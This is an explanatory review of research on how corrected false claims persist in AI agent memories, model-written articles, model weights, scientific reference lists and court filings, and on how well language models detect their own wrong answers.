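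*Unable to Forget* (2025) describes how this failure develops when a text repeatedly updates the same value. With few updates, the model's errors are mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates, it returns much older values and eventually some that never appeared in the text. *Learning to Forget* notes that telling models to ignore the earlier values helps only slightly. These tests are much harder than a single correction, so this weakness may rarely appear in ordinary conversations.

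People and models can also err in opposite directions. In the coloured-ball experiment, people adjusted only about half as much as they should have after a retraction, while many of Park's models adjusted too much and gave up answers that were still right.

The most useful difference between a model and a person is that you can completely remove a false claim from a model's context. The pharmacy can replace the false answer in the chatbot's context with the drug's label, but it can't make the daughter forget that answer.

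## Do corrections reach agent memories, later documents and model weights?

A correction usually fixes only one copy of a false claim. In AI systems, the claim can also remain in conclusions that an agent drew from it and saved separately, in articles that a model wrote from it, and in the weights of a newer model trained on those articles. Agents recover well when the system finds and removes the saved conclusions. There is less evidence on documents and weights, and it is less encouraging.

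### Why a corrected note leaves its conclusions in place

An agent writes notes, retrieves them for later tasks and condenses them into summaries or general rules, but none of these steps updates what came from a note when the note is later corrected. If the pharmacy corrects its chatbot's note about Selmoxin, the chatbot still has the rule it drew from that note, that Corvatine goes well with antibiotics, and may use it to answer the next customer who asks about Corvatine and an antibiotic.

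*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm such derived claims do. In its 50 simulations, an assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek Flash received 24 facts about a fictional supply chain, such as whether a port was open. Six of the facts were wrong at first. As the facts came in, the assistant answered yes-or-no questions about them and saved its answers. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived.

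After the corrections, the models answered 90.7% of questions correctly when an outdated conclusion was still in memory, and 99.6% when the researchers had removed it. When the researchers replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, the models answered 99.1% correctly, so the outdated content, not the extra text, lowered accuracy.

The loss was larger on the public test MemoryAgentBench, whose questions take several steps. For example, a model has to work out which country a company's founder was born in before it can name that country's capital. Chae and colleagues let the models save such intermediate answers and then updated the underlying facts. The table shows accuracy on the 38 questions where the update made the saved answer wrong.

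| What was in memory | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate answer | 92.1% | 97.4% |
| The outdated intermediate answer | 55.3% | 76.3% |

Removing the outdated answer brought accuracy back to the level in the first row. The updated facts were true, so the models could have learned them in training, an advantage a chatbot doesn't have with a customer's prescriptions.

### How long an error lasts in memory

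Routine memory updates remove few errors. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that handles long conversations with text and images. In 133 cases, they replaced the correct value in a memory note with a plausible wrong one and let the conversation finish. The system kept merging new notes into old ones, which could have restored the correct value, but 80% of the errors were still in memory by then.

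The harm depended heavily on whether the right answer also appeared elsewhere in memory. For comparison, the researchers made a harmless edit to the same notes, usually reordering the sentences.

| Right answer available elsewhere? | Cases | Wrong answers after harmless edit | Wrong answers after planted error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 75 | 3% | 71% | 68 points |
| Yes | 58 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

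Jiang and colleagues did not randomly choose which facts had a backup, so the two sets of questions may differ in other ways. But the sets were about equally easy after the harmless edit, so the backup is the most likely reason for the gap. When the model answered wrongly, it quoted an altered note as evidence 97% of the time, which means someone who checked the answer against the model's notes would have found support for it.

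Nobody corrected these errors, so the 80% is not a residual share. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did repair errors in *When Errors Become Memories*, and a residual share can be calculated from their results. They built 15-turn conversations with a simulated user and put one false statement into the assistant's third reply. The error could then spread if the assistant saved it in memory or if the user asked a follow-up question that assumed it was true.

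The error soon became rare in ordinary replies. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the error raised the share of replies containing the false statement by 58 percentage points one turn later, but by only 4 points after twelve turns, partly because the user had often moved on to other subjects. Errors lasted longer in memory, and the researchers could still elicit them by asking directly after they had disappeared from ordinary replies. In a second kind of memory, which saved every exchange as a separate entry and never rewrote it, the false entry stayed for the whole conversation.

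A few turns after the error, the researchers restored the memory, the conversation or both to an error-free state. They then asked directly about the fact at each later turn. They measured the remaining effect as the share of answers containing the error, minus the share in a conversation that never contained the error.

| What the researchers restored | Remaining effect | Residual share |
|---|---|---|
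| Nothing | 17.8 points | 100% |
| The conversation | 12.9 points | 72% |
| The memory | 5.3 points | 30% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 2% |

Cleaning up only the conversation therefore leaves most of the effect when the assistant also has a memory, even though this remedy worked best for errors within a single chat. The researchers made these repairs under ideal conditions, because they knew exactly what the memory should have contained.

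### Errors that come back

Some agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after every step, using the previous summary and the latest observation. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows two false statements through one such run in a text-based simulation. The first, that a metal pot contained an unknown substance, stayed in the summary for several updates even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The second placed the agent in the bathroom when it was in the kitchen. An update corrected the location, but a later one got it wrong again, although the agent had not moved. Choi and colleagues chose this run afterwards as an illustration, so it shows that errors can return after a correction but not how often they do.

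A deleted rule could also return through the records of conversations in which the chatbot followed it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. Suppose the chatbot follows its rule and tells five more customers that Corvatine goes well with antibiotics. The pharmacy then deletes the rule, but the records of those five conversations remain. When the chatbot next looks through its records for general lessons, it may infer the same rule from them.

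The direct evidence that this happens is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. When agents wrote new rules from records made under a flagged rule, those new rules were flagged more often than other rules in most of the six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But some rules may have been flagged only because agents retrieved them for harder tasks, and the results don't include the number of rules in each group.

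A controlled comparison gives better evidence against storing rules. Before each new task, the agent could write itself a rule from raw records of past tasks, which one version saved for later and the other discarded after the task. Discarding the rule raised the success rate in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 points. This doesn't confirm that stored rules reproduce errors, because they could do harm in other ways, for example by being applied to tasks they don't fit. It does suggest that an agent loses little by working out its rules afresh, which leaves fewer old conclusions to compete with a corrected record.

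### Knowing the new fact without using it

Even after a correction reaches an agent's memory, the agent may not act on it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) describes results from STALE, a benchmark about outdated facts. In one example, a user who previously lived in Seattle mentions setting up the utilities in a new apartment in Austin. A memory system built by the benchmark's creators detected that the old fact no longer held in 91% of cases. When the user asked for something open-ended, such as ideas for the weekend, the system's answer took the change into account only 32% of the time. In about two thirds of those failures, the model had the new information in its context.

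These facts were outdated rather than false, and the user never said that anything had changed, so an explicit correction might work better. The gap still resembles the continued influence effect in people.

Sun and He suggest that checks miss this problem because most of them look for false statements in a draft, and a list of weekend ideas can assume the user lives in Seattle without saying so. Their program also checks the draft against the new value of each fact that has changed. This raised the overall score on STALE modestly, from 68.6% to 73.6%.

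### Articles that models write and later read

A false claim can also leave the system when a model writes an article that another model later reads. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated this with 12 facts, each paired with a false version. One fact was that NASA held a 2015 Mars briefing in Washington, and the false version put it in Houston.

Four models each wrote short news-style articles over five rounds, two articles per fact in every round. Each writer received 12 texts. Six gave the false version, two gave the true one and two were shared background. From the third round on, the last two texts were the writer's own articles from the previous round in one condition, and outside material, most of which gave the false version, in the other.

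In the final round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when the writers saw earlier articles and in 85 of 96 when they did not, an increase of 7.29 percentage points. But fewer articles endorsed the claim when the writers saw earlier ones, 14 compared with 22, a fall of 8.33 points. An article can contain a claim without endorsing it. The table follows Liu's four kinds of article, using the Mars briefing as the example.

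| What the article does | Contains the false claim | Endorses it | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only Washington | No | No | No |
| States that the briefing was in Houston | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions Houston and explains that it is wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports that accounts differ between Washington and Houston | Yes | No | No |

An article of the last kind asserts nothing false, so a check for endorsed falsehoods would rate it as highly as one of the first kind. But it passes the false claim to the next writer without giving a reason to leave it out. When the writers received earlier articles, all eight final articles about the briefing contained the Houston claim without endorsing or rejecting it.

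One model, Kimi-K2.6, accounts for six of the seven extra articles with the false claim. The other three models included the claim in nearly every article under both conditions, which left little room for an increase. The 95% interval for the overall increase runs from about 2 to 14 points. The fall in endorsement could easily be chance, since its interval runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 6.

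Liu then tested whether editing old articles would stop the error. Where a past article reported the false version without endorsing or rejecting it, Liu replaced the detail with a vague phrase of the same length. "Place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". The next writers repeated the unrejected false claim about as often, in 36 of 48 articles with the edits and 35 of 48 without them. In a second run, the count was 36 with and without the edits.

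The main reason is that the other texts still contained the error. After one such edit, a model again wrote that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston, a claim it could have taken from any of the six outside texts that gave the false version. The edits also reached only 28 of 60 past articles, a count that includes three additional facts. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well editing would work when the edited articles are the main source of an error. The false version also outnumbered the true one by three to one among the simulation's regular texts, and no text formally corrected the error. It is realistic, though, to assume that uncorrected copies of a well-known falsehood remain on the web, and the same may be true of invented citations in published papers.

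### Correcting a model's weights

If a model is trained on articles containing a false claim, the claim can end up in the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Deleting the articles afterwards doesn't change those weights.

Knowledge editing aims to correct a single fact without retraining the whole model. Editors first look for the parts of the network that contribute most to the answer. One method disturbs the model's internal numbers until it gets the fact wrong, then restores them a few at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The editors then adjust the weights in those parts until the new answer is the most probable.

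The hard part is getting an edited model to apply the consequences of a new fact. A model edited to state that Selmoxin interacts with Corvatine should also recommend halving the dose, and should mention the two drugs as a possible cause when a patient who takes both feels dizzy. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, point to two benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, that test edited models on related questions and on questions that need several steps. In their own experiments, they also tested whether corrections carry over to their consequences, but they corrected models through further training, so their results bear on editing only indirectly.

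Tian and Rizoiu first trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin." When asked directly, the models then preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. To test whether the models would also use the false fact, the researchers used a game with eight city cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. Compared with the same amount of training on true statements, training on false ones raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 points, so the effect on direct answers did not fully carry over to decisions that depended on the same fact.

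The correction had the same limitation. After further training on the true statements, one model preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but won 10.8% of the games, slightly worse than picking a card at random (12.5%). A model that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same training.

This result probably doesn't show that the false claim survived its correction. The corrected model chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Its answers in the game had become almost random. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong. The false training and the correction together seem to have damaged the model's ability to use what it knew about these countries.

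The damage also depended on how the model had learned the falsehood. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected model won 82.7% of games. The 10.8% figure comes from three runs of one model, and with two other models the corrective training reduced performance in the game even when they had never seen a false statement. The result shows that a right answer to a direct question is poor evidence that a correction worked, but it doesn't show that correcting weights generally fails.

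In a related test, further training on text that left out the affected countries didn't remove the error either. The number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Correcting the documents before training worked better, provided the correction covered the whole claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, including 24 who were charged over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts presented the arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

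Correcting only the number would have achieved little, since fewer than half of those 15 accounts gave the figure 183. When Tian and Rizoiu wrote training passages with the right number, 24, but kept the words "arrests for arson", 58% of the models' answers still stated that people had been arrested for arson.

### Finding what came from the claim

The most direct way to carry a correction through an agent's memory is to record which notes each conclusion came from. When a note changes, the system uses this record to find and remove the conclusions that depend on it, then works them out again from the current facts.

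Following every link is safe but wasteful, because many conclusions still hold after a correction. In the supply-chain simulations, only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong afterwards. Chae and colleagues therefore asked a model to record, for each conclusion, only the notes that supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links reached about half of all derived claims but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached only about two thirds of the wrong ones.

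The selective links work because they nearly always include what Chae and colleagues call a certificate, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the conclusion whatever the other inputs are. Suppose an agent raises an alert when at least two of four suppliers are late, and its notes list A, B and C as late. The notes on A and B are a certificate, and the alert is linked to them. If the note on A is wrong, the system follows the link, finds that B and C are still late, keeps the alert and links it to the notes on B and C. If the note on B is wrong too, the system checks again, finds that only C is still late and cancels the alert.

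A more obvious method would link the alert only to notes that could change it on their own. Changing any single note would still leave two late suppliers and so wouldn't change the alert. This method therefore records no links, and the alert stays after both corrections. In the simulations, it missed about 15% of the wrong conclusions. Chae and colleagues prove that recording certificates keeps every stored conclusion consistent with the current facts through any series of corrections. The proof assumes that the system works out each conclusion correctly from all its inputs and that the rules connecting them don't change.

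Using a model to choose the links used 12,500 to 102,000 tokens per simulation and saved about 2,500 tokens of repeated work at most. For short notes like these, an agent would do better to record every link automatically and accept some unnecessary checking. None of this has been tried on long, free-form summaries, where it is much harder to tell which sentence came from which note.

### Delete the note or mark it as wrong?

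None of these experiments compared deleting a false note with keeping it and marking it as wrong, but the indirect evidence favours deletion. Removing outdated conclusions restored nearly all the lost accuracy in the supply-chain simulations. The STALE results show that a model can be given newer information and still follow the old. In the conversations Chen and colleagues tested, merely mentioning a rejected change made answers worse. People need to see a false claim named so that they know which of their beliefs to revise, but that reason doesn't apply to a note that only a model will read.

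Deletion can also fail, because the agent may draw the same wrong conclusion again from whatever remains. The pharmacy should therefore replace the wrong dose with the right one, both in the note and in the conversation records the note came from. It can keep the originals in an archive that the chatbot doesn't search, in case someone later needs to know what the chatbot told customers.

The difference between 68 and 10 points in the MemDoctor experiment suggests that keeping other evidence in memory protects against errors that nobody finds. But that evidence has to be independent. The chatbot's note, its rule about antibiotics and an article based on either would all agree because they come from the same wrong answer, while the drug's label would contradict them.

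To test the repair, the pharmacy could describe a patient on Corvatine who has just started an antibiotic and feels dizzy, and see whether the chatbot brings up the dose. This is a better test than only asking whether Corvatine and Selmoxin interact.

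## How long do invented references and court cases stay on the record?

Most invented references in scientific papers seem to stay there, although nobody has followed them long enough to say for how long. Courts can act within weeks once someone points out an invented case, and the opposing side has a reason to look for one. Invented citations are the best-documented AI errors outside the laboratory because anyone can check whether a cited work exists.

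### Two audits of the scientific record

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked the references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, for a letter published in The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. Many references carry an identifier, such as a DOI, that belongs to one publication. Software looked up each identifier and compared the title registered there with the title in the reference. If the titles differed, the team ran further checks to rule out false alarms and searched four databases for the cited work. They counted the reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the work.

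Among 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a method that never decides whether a particular reference is invented. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives and counted the ones they couldn't find. Some real references always fail to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources. If that background rate stays constant, a later increase must have another cause. In simplified form, the estimate is

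invented references ≈ (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before ChatGPT) × number of references

If the unmatched rate rose from 1% to 1.4%, for example, a million references would include about 4,000 invented ones. The table shows the estimates for August 2025. Three of the archives hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review.

| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
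|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, which assumes that the trends up to August continued until December.

The two audits' rates differ by a factor of 27, far more than these totals suggest. Papers in the PubMed Central sample that Zhao and colleagues used had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found about 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025.

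Much of the gap probably comes from references without a usable identifier, which Topaz's team excluded. These were almost a quarter of the total, and invented references should be unusually common among them because an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The team estimated that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were, but, as noted in Practical Neurology, it did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed.

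The estimate of 146,932 could be too high if authors now cite more sources that the databases don't cover, such as technical reports. Zhao and colleagues used an AI model to filter out non-academic sources, but any increase since 2022 in the sources it missed would count as invented references. Their method can also undercount, because it accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, even if they all copied an invented one. The Lancet figure is close to a minimum for the papers it covers. The larger estimate is a better guide to the scale of the problem, but it is much less certain.

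Neither audit proves that AI wrote any particular reference. Businesses that sell fake papers, for example, also invent sources. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in both audits the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

### Detectors that mislabel real references

An audit's own mistakes can produce an alarming figure. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects its earlier version, which reported that 17% of citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter checked the surveys again and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

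The original program read the citations from PDF files, where the spaces between words often disappear. As a result, it joined identifiers to the text that followed them, could not find the combined strings and labelled the identifiers as invented. It also treated scraps of tables and captions as citations. None of the 939 citations it flagged was a fabricated reference. The program extracted nothing from 16 of the surveys, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

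Nine of the 13 references combined details of real publications into a publication that doesn't exist. One cited a real paper, Self-Refine, under its correct arXiv identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up that identifier would have seemed to confirm the reference.

The two large audits are less prone to these errors. Subtracting the earlier rate removes mistakes that a detector makes at a constant rate, and Topaz's team tested its system on 500 records. İlter's 0.14% is much closer to the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv than to 17%. İlter's figure is rough, though, because two surveys contained 11 of the 13 fabrications, and a different 50 surveys could give a very different rate.

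Manual checks also show a rise in invented references. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched computing-education papers for suspicious references and confirmed each invented one by hand. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one. The researchers also examined 828 references whose authors did not match the publisher's records. In 229 of these, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's database had garbled it.

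Mislabelling is a much bigger problem when someone uses a detector to judge a single paper. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 33 were invented or otherwise faulty and 71 were sound.

| Tool | Faulty references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
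|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Suppose a journal checks 1,000 references, three of them invented. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would probably catch all three but would also flag about 500 real ones. Three documents are too few to establish a tool's usual error rate, but even a tool that flagged only 5% of real references would wrongly flag about 50. An editor therefore has to look up every flagged reference before accusing anyone.

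### How far an invented reference gets

Preprint moderators and journals both let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references reached arXiv despite moderation. The manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references in accepted ones, but the moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected many of those manuscripts for other faults.

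Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication, which shows that peer review and editing seldom remove them from papers that journals accept. The sample includes only preprints that a journal accepted, so it doesn't show how many invented references disappeared because journals rejected the whole paper.

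Corrections after publication have been very rare. Columbia University School of Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, or all but about 45, by the time of the Lancet audit in February 2026. Many of the papers were recent, and their publishers may not have known about the problem. The figure therefore shows that these errors usually go unnoticed, but not how publishers respond once they know. Checking the same papers a year after notifying the publishers would answer that question.

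There is some evidence that other authors reuse invented references, but no good count of how often. Topaz has said that some are already cited in other papers and appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. Topaz also predicted to CBS News that they will end up in clinical guidelines. Invented references are likely to spread through review articles, because researchers use these to find sources. In the Lancet audit, the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

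Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for publications that don't seem to exist. A careful author who searches for an invented title may find it listed and conclude it is real. Two papers can share an invented reference without one having copied it from the other, since the same model could have generated it for both. İlter considers it an open question whether published fabrications spread by copying. Models can also learn these fabrications from the papers they train on.

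### Why one false reference rarely gets corrected

If a real trial of Corvatine were flawed, the journal could retract it and attach a notice to its record, where anyone looking up the trial would see it. An invented trial has no journal or record, so, as Nair points out, there is nothing to retract and no author to contact. Someone has to correct each paper that cites it, and a correction to one doesn't reach readers of the others.

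Reviewers are also unlikely to notice fabricated references. Topaz told ThePrint, in *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), that it is unreasonable to expect them to verify every reference. The fabricated references in the Lancet audit fitted the paper's subject, followed the right format and named real researchers. A reviewer who spotted a wrong detail might take it for an ordinary mistake, because about one in four references in medical journals contains some error.

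Editors disagree about what to do once someone finds an invented reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes several positions. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former medical journal editors, want the whole paper retracted, partly because that might make authors check their references more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented sources, as they might in one article where 18 of 30 references were fabricated. David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks the decision should depend on what the reference supports.

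Correcting most of these papers seems better than retracting them. In the Lancet audit, 91% of them had only one or two fabricated references, and retracting a sound study over a fabricated citation in its introduction would remove good evidence. But an invented source shows that the authors cited something they had not read, so an editor who finds one has good reason to check the other references.

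These references are easier to stop before publication. After peer review, the organisers of ACL 2026, a large conference on language technology, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent works in more than 100. The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts back to their authors when references look suspicious, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of such references. Topaz's team recommends that automatic checks run before peer review and that research-integrity databases add a separate category for fabricated references so that others can track them.

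These checks establish only that a source exists, so a real paper that doesn't support the claim would pass. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers inaccurate or biased citations the bigger problem.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a stronger reason than peer reviewers to check citations, because finding an invented case in an opponent's filing may help them win. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

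The quarterly number of cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models. But the database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, and the quarterly figures would account for only about 700 of them. Charlotin therefore seems to be adding older cases too, so the latest figures may rise. The database also can't include inventions that nobody caught.

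Invented cases sometimes end up in a judge's own ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025), a woman appealed a trial court's refusal to reopen her divorce. The trial court's order relied on cases that did not exist. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge, which is common in many US state courts. The woman's appeal pointed out two fictitious cases. The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined her former husband's lawyer.

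Invented judgments can survive an appeal. Raw Law reports that in September 2025 an Indian appeal tribunal upheld a ruling and repeated several of the judgments the ruling had relied on, some of which were invented. India's Supreme Court later set both decisions aside.

A judge can also withdraw a ruling without an appeal. On 30 June 2025, US federal judge Julien Neals issued an opinion allowing shareholders to continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explains that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research and that the court released an early draft by mistake. The draft cited real cases but included some made-up quotations from them. The company's lawyer listed the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In a footnote to the final version, the court states that it had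 issued a draft by mistake.

The faulty opinion was on the record for 23 days. By then, shareholders suing another company had already cited it to support their own case (Above the Law, 2025), and withdrawing the opinion could not remove the citation from their filing.

Neals also took the draft off the public docket so that nobody would rely on it. Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, did the same with an order a clerk had drafted with AI. Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to restore the originals to preserve the history of the cases. Removal prevents new citations but makes it harder for the public to see what went wrong.

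Legal databases can keep an invented case visible without presenting it as real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) traces how they handled *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous. The judge fined two lawyers for citing invented cases and attached one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as an exhibit. Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, first published the exhibit's text with working links, some of which led to other invented cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer. Both now put a warning above any ruling they identify as discussing invented citations, and they aim to leave those citations unlinked.

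By June 2026, other courts had cited the *Mata* ruling 289 times, by Lexis's count. Only one had cited *Varghese*, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer and described the danger of invented cases. *Varghese* is so notorious that lawyers might have avoided it even without the labels. Topaz's team wants indexing services to add a similar flag to a scientific paper's record so that readers can see when its references are unreliable.

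## Can a model tell that its own answer is wrong?

A model can often tell when it was guessing, but it is much worse at recognising a wrong answer that it would give every time. This weakness limits every form of self-checking, because a system can't fix or withhold an error it hasn't found. Researchers look for errors by asking the model how confident it is, asking the same question several times, or reading the numbers it computes as it answers.

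### What a stated confidence is worth

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence in 60 answers and 60% confidence in the other 40. If 54 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are right, it is perfectly calibrated. If only 42 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are right, its figures are too high by 20 and 10 points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, giving each one weight according to its share of the answers:

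0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points

A perfectly calibrated chatbot may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. One that got 78 of the 100 right and always said "78%" would also be perfectly calibrated, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The chatbot that always says 78% gets 50%, no better than guessing. The perfectly calibrated one that says 90% or 60% gets 71%.

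Current models range from well calibrated to clearly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, and about 82% of its answers were correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident on material where the evidence was buried. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median calibration errors of 6.6 to 7.5 points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models all had errors above 15.7 points.

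*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 questions to 15 models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated, and that newer models did not always improve on older ones. Calibration also varies with difficulty. When *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) counted estimates within 20 years as correct, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time. As the margin narrowed, their confidence did not fall enough to match their accuracy. Stated confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful, although reasoning models were better calibrated.

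Models are also overconfident when choosing which questions to answer. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions, along with a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only above a stated chance of being right. At thresholds of both 75% and 90%, the share of each model's answers that were right fell below the threshold, so all four models would have scored better by declining every question.

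### Asking the same question again

A system usually picks each token partly at random, so a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, like the model that gave three dates for Kalai's birthday. But comparing only the wording of the answers isn't enough. Suppose someone asks the chatbot five times how to change the dose of Corvatine, and it replies "halve it", "take half as much", "cut it by 50%", "cut it by a third" and "don't change it". The first three replies mean the same thing despite their different wording.

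Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced as a test for false claims, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagree. In one common version, software treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. Here the three groups contain 60%, 20% and 20% of the answers:

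entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

The result would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and 1.61 if they all meant different things. Without the grouping, it would be 1.61 even if all five answers recommended half the dose in different words.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, arbitrary wrong answers that tend to change from one attempt to the next. It requires several answers per question, and disagreement among them doesn't prove that the first was wrong. When Kalai and colleagues had the four models answer each question twice and withhold inconsistent answers, the models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

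### Reading the model from the inside

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early study of what models can tell about their own answers. The researchers had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they could answer a question. This worked across several kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds.

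A more recent experiment looked directly at a model's internal numbers. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model that got 75.5% right. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers, that works out as follows:

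| Model's verdict on its answer | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 740 | 167 |
| Wrong | 15 | 78 |

When the model rejected an answer, it was justified 84% of the time. But more than two thirds of the errors passed the check.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the numbers the model computed at the line break just after its answer. A model reads from left to right, so the later request to check can't affect those numbers. The table compares this classifier with the best prediction from outside measures, such as the model's stated confidence and the probabilities of its words. The figures are AUROC values, where 50% is chance.

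| What the researchers predicted | Outside measures | Internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict, for all answers | 90.8% | 98.6% |
| The model's verdict, for wrong answers only | 71.5% | 95.8% |
| Whether a changed answer would be right | 47.5% | 61.4% |

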